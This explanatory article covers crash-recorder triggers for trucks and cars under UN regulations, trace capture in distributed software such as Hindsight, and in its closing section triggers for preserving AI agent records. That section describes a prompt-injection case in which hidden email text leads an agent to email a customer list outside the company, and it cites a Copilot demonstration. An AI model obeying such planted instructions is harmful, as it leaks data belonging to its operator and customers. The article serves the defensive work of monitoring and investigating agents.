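Makers with small volumes or few models have until September 2032 to comply, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until September 2033. NHTSA estimates that the delay will save the industry $35.5 million to $89.8 million before discounting, mainly because makers can add the hardware when they next update a model. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposed the delay, arguing that the changes were small and that full compliance would come more than a decade after Congress's deadline for the rule. Until the end of August 2031, up to a quarter of a maker's new cars with recorders may still have the five-second window, and many of those cars will be on the road long after that.

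## Triggers for accidents that leave no crash pulse

A longer recording window is no help if the trigger never fires, and a vehicle can kill someone without slowing enough to set it off. Suppose an 18-tonne truck travelling at 30 km/h strikes an 80 kg pedestrian and carries them along. The two share the truck's momentum, so their common speed is

18,000 × 30 ÷ 18,080 = 29.87 km/h

When a truck hits a pedestrian, it may lose only 0.13 km/h while the pedestrian gains almost 30 km/h. That loss is about a sixtieth of the 8 km/h change in speed that triggers a car's recorder. A 1.5-tonne car that hits the same person at 40 km/h loses about 2 km/h, a quarter of the threshold.

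In general, a vehicle of mass M that hits a stationary body of mass m at speed v, and carries it along, loses

v × m / (M + m)

To lose 8 km/h, the car would have to hit the pedestrian at 158 km/h, and the truck would have to hit them at about 1,800 km/h. Hitting a car also slows a heavy truck very little. A 40-tonne truck would have to hit a stationary 1.2-tonne car at 275 km/h to lose 8 km/h.

Potholes would also trigger a threshold low enough to detect the pedestrian impact. A pothole can change a vehicle's velocity by 1.8 km/h, more than ten times the effect of the pedestrian on the truck. Regulators have therefore looked for other signs of an accident, such as hard braking, a safety system activating, or the vehicle stopping.

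### What a truck's recorder saves

UN Regulation No 169, published in Polish as UNECE's *Regulamin ONZ nr 169* (2024), sets the rules for recorders in buses and in trucks over 3.5 tonnes. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/2220* (2024) applies them in the European Union. According to the European Commission, new vehicle types have needed a recorder since 7 January 2026, and all new vehicles will need one from 7 January 2029.

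Air bags could not be the main trigger. *Heavy Vehicle Event Data Recorder* (2022), a study for the Commission by the British transport research company TRL, found that they are uncommon in European trucks and buses. TRL approached 27 manufacturers and other interested parties, interviewed eight, and found little experience with any kind of trigger for these vehicles.

Whichever trigger fires, the recorder saves data from 20 seconds before time zero to 10 seconds after. It records speed and acceleration four times a second, and the state of the pedals, steering and most warning systems ten times a second. These warning systems include, if the truck has them, those that warn of a cyclist in the blind spot or a pedestrian in front as the truck moves off. A truck with every listed system stores about 7,000 values for each event.

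The record may still not show the impact. If the pedestrian is in contact with the truck for 50 milliseconds, an acceleration sample has only a one-in-five chance of falling within that time. The speed reading, with a resolution of 1 km/h, is too coarse to show the impact either. Investigators can see whether the driver braked or a warning sounded, but may have to work out when the impact happened from camera footage or marks on the road. As in cars, the record has no date or time, so investigators must match it to an accident by the ignition count or, in some trucks, by engine hours.

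### Sudden deceleration

The first trigger in Regulation 169 is a change in speed at a rate of more than 3.25 m/s², lasting at least 0.7 seconds. The smallest loss of speed that meets it is

3.25 × 0.7 = 2.3 m/s, or 8.2 km/h

This is almost the same loss of speed that triggers a car's recorder, but the truck has nearly five times as long to reach it, so hard braking is enough. TRL looked at seven heavy-vehicle recorders on the North American market and found that this kind of trigger was the most common, with thresholds from 11.3 to 19.5 km/h per second. The UN figure is equivalent to 11.7, near the sensitive end of that range.

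This trigger depends on the driver's reaction. If a truck turns across a cyclist the driver cannot see, the driver has no reason to brake and the recorder saves nothing. The recorder does save an emergency stop at a changing traffic light, which takes up a place in memory.

Read literally, the condition also misses some violent crashes. A truck that stopped in 94 milliseconds, like the car in the earlier wall crash, would come to rest well before the required 0.7 seconds had passed. Unless the driver had braked hard beforehand, the recorder would need another trigger to save the event.

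### Intervention by a safety system

The recorder must also save an event when any of four systems acts:

- **Supplemental restraints**, such as air bags and belt pretensioners, when the vehicle commands them to deploy
- **Anti-lock brakes**, when they intervene to stop a wheel from locking
- **Advanced emergency braking**, including braking for pedestrians and cyclists where the system can detect them
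- **Stability control**, when it intervenes to correct a skid or prevent a rollover

Only the restraints lock the record, as they do in a car.

Emergency braking is the most promising of the four triggers for collisions with pedestrians, because its sensors can detect a person before the truck reaches them. But if the sensors miss the person, the system neither brakes nor triggers the recorder. The recorder also saves events in which the braking worked and nobody was hurt. Some of the people TRL interviewed already used emergency or hard braking as a trigger to save safety data, and TRL warned that such triggers could record events without a collision.

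Anti-lock brakes and stability control respond to loss of grip, so they may act on ice or gravel when no other road user is near, and a truck can run someone over without activating them if its wheels are gripping well. The regulation does not require makers to install a system just to trigger the recorder, so an older or simpler design may have fewer triggers.

### Last stop

The third trigger relies on drivers stopping after an accident. It fires when the vehicle has stood still for 20 seconds, or when it is stationary and someone applies the parking brake or turns off the master switch. Time zero is the moment the vehicle reached 0 km/h, so the record contains the 20 seconds before it stopped.

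The last-stop trigger can preserve a collision that no sensor detected, even if the driver barely braked, as long as the driver stops soon afterwards. A truck that continues at 30 km/h and then slows at 1 m/s² covers about 130 metres in its last 20 seconds of movement. If it hit the pedestrian farther back than that, the record begins too late to include the collision. If the driver learns of the collision only after returning to the depot, the record shows the truck parking there instead.

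The regulation also does not require a recorder to save data after it loses power or its connection to the systems that supply the data. A crash that destroys the battery may therefore prevent a last-stop record, because the vehicle has not yet stood still for the required 20 seconds.

Ordinary driving sets off this trigger many times a day. Once the 20-second condition has fired, it cannot fire again until the vehicle has travelled at 24 km/h or more for at least six seconds, which prevents many repeat triggers when a vehicle is creeping forward in a traffic jam. The limit does not apply to the parking brake, so a driver who sets the brake at every delivery can trigger a new recording each time.

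### How soon a record disappears

The permanent memory must hold at least five events, and new ones replace old ones under the same rules as in cars. If no record is locked, the fifth trigger after an accident normally overwrites the accident's record. The invented intervals below show how much the time until that happens depends on the vehicle's work.

| Vehicle | Interval between triggers | Record overwritten after |
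|---|---|---|
| City bus | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Delivery truck | 15 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Long-distance truck, two triggers a day | half a day | 2½ days |

A single accident could also take up several places in memory. If the emergency brakes act, the truck decelerates sharply, the anti-lock system intervenes and the truck stops, four trigger conditions are met within seconds. The regulation lets makers leave out triggers that would save overlapping data, but it does not prevent the record from being lost when people move the truck afterwards. Five short moves around a yard, with the parking brake applied after each, could overwrite the record of the accident.

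TRL concluded that the effective triggers mostly capture, and then overwrite, data that contain no collision, and it asked whether that was acceptable. It probably is for a fatal accident that the driver notices, because the truck stays where it is and the police can secure the recorder. It is much less acceptable when a cyclist reports the next morning that a bus knocked them down, because the recorder may have overwritten the data before the bus finished its route.

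### The dispute over last stop

Germany made the case for the last-stop trigger at a UN meeting in March 2023, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Statement on EDR provisions for heavy-duty vehicles* (2023), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. Its delegate presented figures from the country's Federal Statistical Office showing that a significant proportion of accidents between heavy vehicles and vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, happened below 50 km/h. Germany argued that better data on these accidents would help researchers prevent them. The European Commission agreed, and wanted the UN to adopt the regulation that November so that the EU could make it compulsory.

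The United States objected that the draft was incomplete, with a lot of text still in brackets. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R HD-EDR* (2023), its delegate said in October that the Commission and European governments had "ignored repeated concerns about the technical deficiencies with the last stop trigger". The delegate also cited the lack of worldwide data on heavy-vehicle recorders and warned that rules built around European vehicles could create trade barriers for vehicles made in North America. Canada agreed that adoption was premature.

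The session report does not list the technical deficiencies. The Commission and Germany replied that they had asked several times for evidence of the American concerns. Most of the countries entitled to decide then adopted the draft. The United States had no say in the decision because it has not signed the 1958 agreement under which the UN issues these regulations.

Both sides were short of evidence. Germany's figures show that slow collisions are common, but not how many of them the "last stop" trigger would preserve. Estimating that would require knowing how often drivers stop within 20 seconds of hitting someone, and how often the recorder overwrites the recording before anyone reads it. As reported, the Americans objected without naming a particular fault that Europe could answer or correct.

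In January 2025, less than seven months after the regulation took effect, the UN working group received a proposal to adjust the last stop trigger because it wore out memory, as listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 169*. Permanent memory can be rewritten only a limited number of times, and a vehicle that stops often reaches that limit quickly. GM had raised the same concern about cars two decades earlier, when NHTSA proposed a sensitive trigger for their recorders.

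A formal proposal in July 2026, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R169* (2026), would let recorders hold records of the 20-second stops in volatile memory. The recorder would copy them to permanent memory only if another trigger fired or someone turned off the master switch. A bus could then stop all day without wearing out the permanent memory. But if a crash cut the power before the recorder copied them, the records would be lost. The site lists the proposal as approved, with amendments, by the UN's working party on vehicle safety.

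On 4 September 2026, the Commission and Germany proposed that the volatile buffer hold at least five different stops, with each new one replacing the oldest. The recorder would also have to save the most recent stops without interfering with records from other triggers, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The second requirement is more useful because a bus can currently brake automatically for a pedestrian and lose the record after five ordinary stops. Separate storage would protect that record from being overwritten by last-stop records, though not by records of later hard braking. It would not lengthen the window for the stops themselves, so a bus that makes a qualifying stop every three minutes would still replace all five within 15 minutes.

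Meanwhile, the international vehicle manufacturers' association OICA and the European suppliers' association CLEPA had raised broader objections to the triggers. Their paper of 1 May 2026 called last stop, safety-system activation and sudden deceleration unreliable indications of a crash. GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) summarises their argument, which concerned new UN rules for automated driving that reuse the trigger definitions for ordinary recorders. The associations considered sudden deceleration too sensitive a trigger for a system that must store detailed driving data over several months.

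The industry is right that these events are poor evidence of a crash, and Regulation 169 acknowledges that its triggers do not always coincide with an accident. How much this matters depends on the storage. If a truck brakes hard ten times a day, a memory that holds five events loses the oldest record within hours, while one that must keep every event for six months needs room for about 1,800.

As alternatives, the associations suggested using restraint deployment or a new, independent trigger alongside the automated system's own collision detection. Restraint deployment has the original problem, because hitting a pedestrian will not normally set off a truck's air bag. The proposal therefore depends on whether the automated system's cameras and other sensors can recognise that the truck has hit someone. A few days earlier, the Commission had noted in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*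 (2026) that Regulation 169 offers no representative delta-V threshold for automated trucks and buses. Manufacturers could set their own but would not have to.

### Cars that hit pedestrians

UN Regulation No 160, which covers cars and vans, has one trigger designed for these collisions. The recorder must save an event when the vehicle activates a vulnerable road user secondary safety system, a device outside the passenger compartment that deploys to reduce injuries. One example is a bonnet that springs up to cushion a pedestrian's head. With such a system, the 40 km/h collision at the start of this section can produce a record even though the car loses only 2 km/h.

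The recorder also locks this record, but the regulation does not require cars to have the device. If a car lacks one, or the device does not deploy, the recorder saves nothing unless the collision meets another trigger. The device may not deploy, for instance, when a pedestrian walks into the side of the car without touching the part of the bumper that holds the sensors.

Regulation 169 lets some trucks use these car triggers too. The vehicle must weigh no more than 12 tonnes and have deployable restraints, and above 8 tonnes the maker must show that the triggers work equally well. The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers, opposed this extra test in 2023. It argued that trucks derived from lighter vehicles share their safety design, and that the weight limit was arbitrary. Some kind of test is reasonable, because a 7.5-tonne truck that hits an 80 kg pedestrian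 at 30 km/h loses only 0.32 km/h, a twenty-fifth of the car threshold, and the car rules have no last-stop trigger. But the 8-tonne limit is hard to defend, because it exempts this truck from the test.

A draft amendment to Regulation 160 would add automatic emergency braking to the triggers for car recorders. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026) reports that the recorder would treat braking separately from impacts, with its own time zero and a provision for events that overlap within 300 milliseconds. In March 2026 the drafting group agreed to save 2.5 seconds of data before the braking and 2.5 seconds after, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Subgroup on EDR* (2026).

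At 40 km/h a car covers about 28 metres in 2.5 seconds. If the system brakes at 8 m/s², it stops the car in 1.4 seconds, so the record would contain all of the braking and a little of what followed. It would contain much less of the driver's behaviour beforehand than a truck's record, which starts 20 seconds before the trigger. As in trucks, the trigger would also save records of successful stops and would not fire for people the sensors failed to detect.

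The amendment would do more than add a trigger, and much of the disagreement is about the data. At a UN meeting in April 2026, the American carmakers' representative stressed that event data recorders were not intended as research tools. Germany wanted them to store the status of distraction and drowsiness warning systems, over a longer period before the crash. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* reports that the United Kingdom wanted more research and a longer transition, and that the United States asked for the draft to go back to the working group. The August draft set the transition for 2031 to 2033, which was close to what the industry had requested and later than the 2029 date the Commission had wanted.

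### Detecting the impact itself

These substitutes all detect something that happens around a collision. Engineers have also proposed a trigger based on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because a light impact causes a small but sudden change in acceleration.

If the force between the truck and the pedestrian rises and falls evenly over 50 milliseconds of contact, the truck's deceleration peaks at only 1.5 m/s², well below the threshold for sudden deceleration. But it reaches that peak in 25 milliseconds, so the jerk is about 59 m/s³. Hard braking that builds up to 6 m/s² over half a second produces a jerk of 12 m/s³, about a fifth as much.

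A pothole jolts the car even harder. A jolt of 5 g within ten milliseconds has a jerk of thousands of metres per second cubed, so a simple threshold cannot distinguish a pedestrian collision from a pothole. TRL found that nobody had shown jerk could detect these collisions or reject potholes, and none of the companies it interviewed had tried it. It recommended computer simulations and physical trials before any rule. The Commission has since made jerk-based triggers and adjusted delta-V thresholds priorities for the next round of work, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Input for EDR Step 3 topics*.

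### Logs that need no crash

A crash recorder may not show whether the driver or the system was in control of an automated car. UN regulators assigned that function to a separate device, the data storage system for automated driving. Doherty (2021), in slides on the UN's work, distinguishes it from the event data recorder and links it to automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate for the driver and prompt the driver to take over when they reach their limits.

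UN Regulation No 157, which governs such systems, requires the device to add an entry whenever certain things happen:

- The system switches on or off, or the driver overrides it
- The system asks the driver to take over
- An emergency manoeuvre starts or ends
- The system begins to bring the car to a safe stop because the driver has not responded
- The system or the vehicle suffers a severe failure
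- The car detects a collision, or its event data recorder triggers

Each entry has a date and time. The regulation sets no single capacity for all countries, but makers must document how much their device can store. When the device is full, it overwrites the oldest entry first, so it is another loop buffer. Its retention window depends on how often the system changes state.

Such entries are small. Suppose a device stores 3,000 of them at 20 bytes each, and the car adds 20 a day. The entries take up 60 kilobytes and cover the last 150 days. Five truck events of 7,000 two-byte values each take up 70 kilobytes and cover two and a half minutes of driving.

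The log can therefore help when an accident triggered no recording and comes to light late. If a pedestrian reports after a month that a car struck them at a known time, investigators can look up whether the automated system was driving. The log doesn't show how fast the car was going or whether it braked. The event data recorder would have stored both if it had triggered, but without the date or time. Because the log tracks the automated system, it may have no entry for that day if the driver was in control for the whole trip.

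## Triggered capture in large software systems

A truck's sensors barely register a collision with a pedestrian. Failing software often gives a clearer signal, such as an error code or a long delay, so reliable triggers are easier to build. Saving the record is harder, because one request to a large website may pass through dozens of machines, each holding only part of the record.

### The record of one request

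Engineers call the full record of one request a trace. When a customer places an order, for example, a gateway receives the request and calls an order service, which calls the stock and payment services. The gateway gives the request an identifying number, the trace ID, and every service labels its entries with that number. A central program called a collector can then join the entries from all the machines. Each unit of work in the trace, such as one call to the payment service, is a span.

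Zhang and colleagues, who built a tracing system called Hindsight, cite Facebook figures of several megabytes per traced request and about a billion traces a day. Even at two megabytes each, the traces would total two petabytes a day, so operators keep only a sample. They try to keep or discard each trace as a whole, because an incomplete one may lack data from the machine where the fault began.

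### Head sampling

In head sampling, the system decides at the start of a request whether to trace it. The gateway marks a small random share of requests, the mark travels with them, and the services record nothing for the rest. Jaeger, an open-source tracing system, marks 0.1 percent by default, according to Zhang and colleagues, and some companies mark as few as 0.001 percent. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) gives 5 percent as an example of a common fixed rate.

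This is cheap and works well for studying ordinary traffic. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, a guide from the open-source project whose tools many companies use to collect traces, notes that 1 percent or less can represent a busy system very accurately. But the choice comes before anything has gone wrong, so a failing request is no more likely to have a trace than any other. At 0.1 percent, the chance of holding the trace of a given rare failure is one in a thousand. If the failure happens *n* times, the chance of having at least one trace of it is

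1 − 0.999^*n*

It takes 693 failures to reach an even chance of capturing a trace of at least one. At five failures a day, that is more than four months. In that time, the error counts may include every failure while the engineers have no trace of any.

An engineer is far less likely to have all the traces needed when the explanation involves several requests. If ten requests waited in the same queue and the gateway samples each one independently at 0.1 percent, the chance of having all ten traces is 10⁻³⁰.

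### Tail sampling

In tail sampling, every service records spans for every request and sends them to a collector, which waits until the request's trace is probably complete and then keeps or discards it. The operator can configure the collector to keep all traces with errors, all slow ones and a small random share of the rest.

OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026) documents how the project's own version works. By default it waits 30 seconds and holds up to 50,000 traces in a loop buffer, which may overwrite a trace before the collector has judged it. To prevent this, the retention window has to be longer than the wait, which limits the rate of new traces to

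50,000 ÷ 30 s ≈ 1,667 per second

At 5,000 traces a second, each trace stays in the buffer for only ten seconds, and the collector loses it before checking it for errors. An operator can enlarge the buffer, which takes more memory, or shorten the wait before the check, which makes it more likely that some spans will arrive too late. By default, if a span arrives after its trace has left the buffer, the processor treats it as a new trace and decides separately whether to keep it. It may then discard the late span even though it kept the rest of the trace.

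All the spans of a trace must also reach the same collector, so a large system needs another layer of software to route them. According to OpenTelemetry's guide, tail sampling can take dozens or hundreds of machines. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it needs 100 times the collector capacity of head sampling at 1 percent, because the services send all their trace data to the collector, which then discards most of it.

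### How Hindsight works

Zhang and colleagues argue that most of this expense comes from sending and processing trace data, while writing them to a machine's own memory costs little. Their alternative, retroactive sampling, is to record every request locally and collect a trace only after a trigger fires. They first posted the design in 2022 and published it at a systems conference in 2023. It works as follows:

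1. A request arrives and receives a trace ID, as in other tracing systems.
2. Each service that handles the request writes its trace data to a pool of memory on its own machine. The pool consists of 32-kilobyte blocks, and each block holds data from only one request at a time.
3. A background program on the machine keeps an index of which blocks belong to which trace. When the pool is 80 percent full, it starts to discard whole traces, beginning with the one that has gone longest without new data.
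4. If a service detects a symptom, such as an error or an unusually long delay, it fires a trigger with the request's trace ID.
5. A coordinating program finds the other machines that handled the request and tells them to save their parts.
6. Each machine protects its part from being overwritten and sends it to the collector.

To find the other machines, the coordinator follows "breadcrumbs", which are addresses that a request leaves behind as it moves through the system. Suppose the payment service in the earlier example reports an error. Its machine holds a breadcrumb pointing back to the order service, which called it. The order service's machine has one pointing back to the gateway and can also have one pointing forward to the stock service. The coordinator reaches all four machines this way without contacting the thousands that didn't handle the order.

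A trigger can also save other requests along with the one that showed the symptom, which is useful when a request is slow only because something ahead of it blocked the queue. One test of Hindsight added ten expensive requests to the normal traffic of a distributed file system. Whenever a request had waited unusually long, the trigger fired and saved the ten requests that had most recently left the queue. Hindsight captured all ten expensive requests, along with 17 ordinary ones from around the same time.

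### Tests against head and tail sampling

For the main test, the researchers built an artificial application of 93 services, modelled on request data from Alibaba, and ran it on 544 processor cores. They marked a random 1 percent of requests as problem cases as they finished. They then raised the load up to 14,000 requests a second and counted how many problem cases each method captured with every span intact.

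| Method | Problem cases captured | Loss of peak throughput | Highest network use reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | about 1% | very small | 1.4 MB/s |
| Tail sampling, spans sent in the background | about 100% at 1,000 requests/s, 71% at 2,000, 28% at 3,000 | 14% | 78 MB/s |
| Tail sampling, services wait while sending | 47 a second at best, at 6,000 requests/s | 42% | 72 MB/s |
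| Hindsight | 99–100% at every load | under 3.5% | 2.6 MB/s |

At 6,000 requests a second, there are about 60 problem cases a second. Tail sampling captured roughly 78 percent of them when the services waited for their spans to be delivered. When the services sent spans in the background instead, full queues made them drop some. At peak load, 98.8 percent of the traces that tail sampling then kept were incomplete, so it captured fewer complete problem cases than head sampling did.

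The test measured how well each method collects a trace once a request has been identified as a problem. It did not measure detection, because the test application fired Hindsight's trigger directly for every marked request. The comparison is fair, since the tail sampler could look for a label on the same requests. But the 99 percent is a share of the requests that fired the trigger, and Hindsight would capture far fewer failures if its triggers missed half of them. The tail sampler's results also depend on the size of its collector, and it would lose fewer traces with more machines.

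A smaller test measured the overhead of recording on two services that did almost nothing but pass on requests. Without tracing, the services handled 71,000 requests a second. Hindsight reduced this by 0.9 percent and tail sampling by 41.7 percent. Hindsight's background programs, coordinator and collector together used 0.3 of a processor core. Tail sampling used 4.5 cores and still lost 94 percent of its data.

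### A faulty trigger

In a car's recorder, false alarms can push out the record of a real crash. Hindsight has the same weakness in principle, because the network and the collector can handle only a limited number of traces. A test of this weakness limited each machine to sending one megabyte a second and used three triggers, which fired for 0.1 percent, 1 percent and 50 percent of requests, the last representing a fault.

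Hindsight still captured nearly all the traces from the two rarer triggers, because it gives each trigger its own queue and a share of the capacity. It collected about 2,000 complete traces a second in total, and the faulty trigger got whatever capacity the others left. At 20,000 requests a second, for example, the rarer triggers would account for 220 of those traces, leaving 1,780 for the 10,000 requests that set off the faulty trigger, or about 18 percent of them. A car's recorder doesn't divide its capacity by cause, although the lock on air bag records protects the most serious events.

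When the machines have to drop traces, they must all drop the same ones. If ten machines each hold part of every trace and each discards half at random, only one trace in 1,024 stays complete. Hindsight instead uses a fixed formula to calculate each trace's priority from its ID. Every machine then ranks the traces the same way without communicating, so half of the traces can stay complete.

### Symptoms that come too late

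Zhang and colleagues designed Hindsight for problems whose symptoms a program can detect and that appear soon after their cause. If a symptom appears after Hindsight's retention window, called the event horizon, the trace can no longer be saved.

The researchers measured this by deliberately delaying the triggers. With a pool of 10 megabytes per machine, Hindsight captured almost every trace with no delay, 58 percent after half a second, and less than 20 percent after 0.6 seconds. With 100 megabytes, it captured over 90 percent with delays of up to three seconds, but less than 20 percent by 6.4 seconds. They estimate that the default pool of one gigabyte gives an event horizon of about a minute.

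In the two-service test at full speed, the event horizon was only 5.2 seconds. The time available to trigger a capture is therefore shortest when the system is busiest, which may also be when it is most likely to fail. A trace also becomes incomplete as soon as any machine overwrites its part. If the payment service's machine overwrites its data after five seconds, a trigger after ten seconds cannot recover the complete trace, even if every other machine keeps its data for a minute.

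Finding the other machines took less than 13 milliseconds under a normal number of triggers and less than 100 milliseconds under severe overload. This leaves nearly all the time before the data is overwritten for detecting the symptom.

Some failures take much longer to notice. Suppose a shop's software charges a customer twice. Both payments go through quickly and return a success code, so no trigger fires, and the customer finds the second charge the next morning. An engineer who looks up the trace ID finds nothing in Hindsight, because each machine discarded its part of the trace within about a minute. A tail sampler that keeps only errors and slow requests would also have discarded the trace. Head sampling at 0.1 percent would have kept it one time in a thousand. It therefore makes sense to combine a trigger with a random sample, which Hindsight can do by firing a trigger immediately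 for a chosen share of requests.

More memory would help only up to a point. If one gigabyte holds a minute of data, a full day takes 1,440 gigabytes on every machine. Zhang and colleagues also suggest recording fewer requests, so that the same memory covers a longer time. But to stretch a minute to an hour, the system could record only one request in 60. That would be head sampling again, at a somewhat better rate, and a given failure would have a 1.7 percent chance of leaving any trace.

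Triggers that check one service at a time can miss a problem even when its symptom appears promptly. *Trace Tail Sampling Inside the Storage Engine* (2026), from the open-source monitoring project Apache SkyWalking, gives the example of an order that passes through three services via a message queue. No service takes longer than 380 milliseconds, but the order takes 1,150 milliseconds in total because it waits between services. A rule that keeps any service call longer than 500 milliseconds would miss this order, whereas a tail sampler can measure the duration of the whole trace. Zhang and colleagues say that Hindsight's triggers can reproduce every existing tail-sampling rule, but to catch an order like this, some service would need the order's start time.

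If an application crashes, its trace data survive because the background program can still read the memory that holds them. The data are lost if the operating system or the hardware fails.

### Sampling in 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues found in a 2023 paper that head sampling still dominated in practice, and two years later *Trace Sampling 2.0* described it as common. Tail sampling is also available in widely used software. OpenTelemetry's tail sampling processor was still officially in beta in May 2026, but according to the project's guide, larger systems that have to sample almost always need tail sampling.

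Developers have been trying to reduce the computing resources that triggered capture needs, or to allow more time before deciding which traces to keep. Elastic, a search and monitoring company, contributed a way to hold traces on disk until that decision is made, which it says cuts memory use by up to 65 percent but takes more processing. Storing the traces on disk makes it practical to wait longer.

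SkyWalking's new version, released in September 2026, stores every trace and, by default, keeps it for at least 30 minutes. When the database next reorganises its files after that, it keeps only the traces of requests that took at least half a second or contained an error, plus a random 10 percent of the rest. Anyone who notices a problem within half an hour can therefore look up any request, even one that appeared healthy. This requires enough storage for all the traces from that period. At the 200 megabytes a second that Zhang and colleagues measured on one machine, half an hour of traces takes 360 gigabytes.

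SkyWalking also keeps the trace if the sampling software crashes or cannot evaluate a rule. This is a sensible default because an operator cannot recover a discarded trace. The feature is off unless the operator enables it, and 30 minutes would still be too short for the customer who was charged twice. That customer's trace would have a 10 percent chance of being kept, unless the operator had added a rule to keep all payments.

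Retroactive sampling remains less established. VictoriaMetrics (2026), a monitoring software company, built a prototype for OpenTelemetry based on the Hindsight paper and said that OpenTelemetry's collector had no such feature yet. Each machine stores its full spans on disk and sends the central server a 33-byte summary of each one, with the trace ID, start time, end time and status. The server decides which traces to keep, and the machines send those in full. Because the server receives the times of every span, it can detect an order that is slow overall even when no single span is slow.

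In the company's own test at 15,000 to 30,000 spans a second, the prototype used 70 percent less network traffic and 60 to 70 percent less processing and memory than ordinary tail sampling. The advantage shrinks if the operator's rules depend on many details of each request, because the summaries then have to include those details. *Mint* (2024), a research system, instead tries to keep some information about every request.

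### Flight recorders inside programs

Some programming languages now come with a recorder that covers a single running program. The name "flight recorder" comes from aviation, but the tool works more like a car's recorder because it saves its buffer when triggered.

Java's flight recorder can run continuously and keep, for example, the last six hours of data, according to Oracle's *Flight Recorder*. It records events such as a thread (one of the program's parallel tasks) waiting more than ten milliseconds for access to shared data. It writes the buffer to a file when an operator requests it or a rule triggers. A window of hours gives a person time to notice a problem and save the recording by hand.

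The Go language added a flight recorder in version 1.25, with a much shorter window. Amedee and Knyszek (2025), in *Flight Recorder in Go 1.25*, demonstrate it on a small web server for a number-guessing game. Most requests take microseconds, but a few take more than 100 milliseconds. They set the recorder to hold at least the last 200 milliseconds and to save its contents the first time a request takes more than 100 milliseconds. The saved recording shows that almost every task stopped for about 100 milliseconds and resumed when one task finished. That task sent a report once a minute and locked the players' data until the report had gone through, although it needed the lock only while copying the numbers.

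Something other than the slow requests caused the delay, so a record of those requests alone might not have revealed it. The recorder captured the cause because it saves everything the program did during the window. It does not record activity on other machines, however, so it could not have shown why a report was slow to arrive at its destination.

Amedee and Knyszek recommend a window about twice as long as the event under investigation, such as ten seconds for a request that times out after five. Go's source code sets a default window of ten seconds and a default size limit of 10 mebibytes (about 10.5 million bytes). A busy service can produce 10 megabytes of trace data a second and reach that limit in about one second, so its operator has to raise the limit to keep the full ten seconds. The example program stops recording after it saves one file, so if the first slow request turns out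 to be harmless, the program won't record the next one.

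## What could trigger preservation of an AI agent's record

Triggers in large software systems mostly respond to errors and delays, but an AI agent can do serious harm without causing either. Suppose a company's agent answers email from suppliers, and one message contains hidden text telling it to send the customer list to an outside address. The agent treats the text as an instruction, looks up the list and emails it. It has permission to read the customer database and send email, so every call succeeds. It then answers the supplier and reports that the task is done, and the activity log shows an ordinary run with no errors.

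Security researchers call this attack a prompt injection. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives a similar example and cites a real demonstration. Testers planted instructions in an email and got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to reveal sensitive information without the user's knowledge.

A truck's recorder has the same difficulty when the truck hits a pedestrian, because the collision harms someone else and hardly disturbs the truck. But an operator can observe an agent in more ways than it can observe a truck, so six kinds of trigger are possible.

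| Trigger | What it observes | When it can fire |
|---|---|---|
| Error or refused permission | Error codes, time-outs, crashes, denied requests | Within milliseconds |
| Consequential action | Calls that delete data, pay money, use credentials or contact a new outside system | Before the action takes effect |
| Monitor score | The text of the run or the model's internal activity | During the run or some time after it |
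| Mismatch | Differences between the agent's report and what happened | Usually after the run |
| Complaint or outside notice | Reactions of users, customers and other organisations | Seconds to months later |
| Manual hold | Whatever a person notices | When that person acts |

### Errors and refused permissions

Errors are the easiest trigger to add because the software already produces them, just as a car's recorder can reuse the signal that fires the air bag. They can also reveal a fault in a run whose result looks acceptable. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that looks up each customer's order history before giving advice. When the order system limits the number of requests, the lookup sometimes fails and the agent gives generic advice. The customer may not notice, but the log contains the failed call.

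Many errors are harmless. An agent may guess a file's location, get an error and find the file on its next attempt. According to Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, agents that fix problems in software projects often take more than 40 steps. If each step has a 2 percent chance of an error, the share of 40-step runs with at least one is

1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55 percent

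A trigger that fires on any error would therefore save more than half of these runs. The operator can restrict it to errors the agent never overcame, or to the same error occurring several times in a row. The 150-millisecond limit in a car's trigger similarly excludes ordinary braking.

A refused permission is usually a stronger sign of trouble. If an agent that answers supplier email asks for the payroll file, someone should probably find out why, even though the system refused the request. Like the record from a truck whose emergency brakes worked, the agent's record shows a danger that a safeguard stopped. To interpret it, an investigator needs to know which permissions applied at the time. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, therefore treats permissions as a separate category of log data and does not accept the agent's identity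 as a substitute.

Neither kind of trigger fires in the email example. Huo and colleagues contrast agents with traditional programs, which throw an exception at the point of failure. An agent can fail silently, and the consequences of an early mistake may appear only many steps later.

### Consequential actions

Some tool calls matter enough to justify saving the run, regardless of why the agent made them. They include deleting data, making a payment, using a password and contacting an outside system for the first time. A program placed between the agent and its tools can recognise such a call from its type and contents. In the email example, it would trigger a save if the company had never written to that address before.

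This trigger can fire before any harm occurs. The program copies the run so far to separate storage, lets the call proceed and adds the remaining steps as they happen. Copying first matters if the action might destroy the record. Ezell and colleagues cite an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. An activity log stored only on that computer might have become unreadable too.

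The trigger misses harm from calls that are not on the operator's list. If the agent sends the customer list to a supplier that the company writes to every day, the trigger does not fire because the address is not new. It also does not fire if the agent enters a wrong figure in a database, because the change looks like any other edit.

How much data a trigger preserves depends on the agent's job. An agent that issues refunds makes a payment in nearly every run, so a payment trigger saves nearly everything. The last-stop trigger has the same problem on a city bus, where it fires at every long stop. The operator can limit the payment trigger to large refunds or first-time recipients, but may then miss a series of small wrong payments. A trigger for new contacts fires most often in an agent's first weeks, when almost every contact is new. That is a reasonable time to save more, since the operator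 doesn't yet know how the agent behaves.

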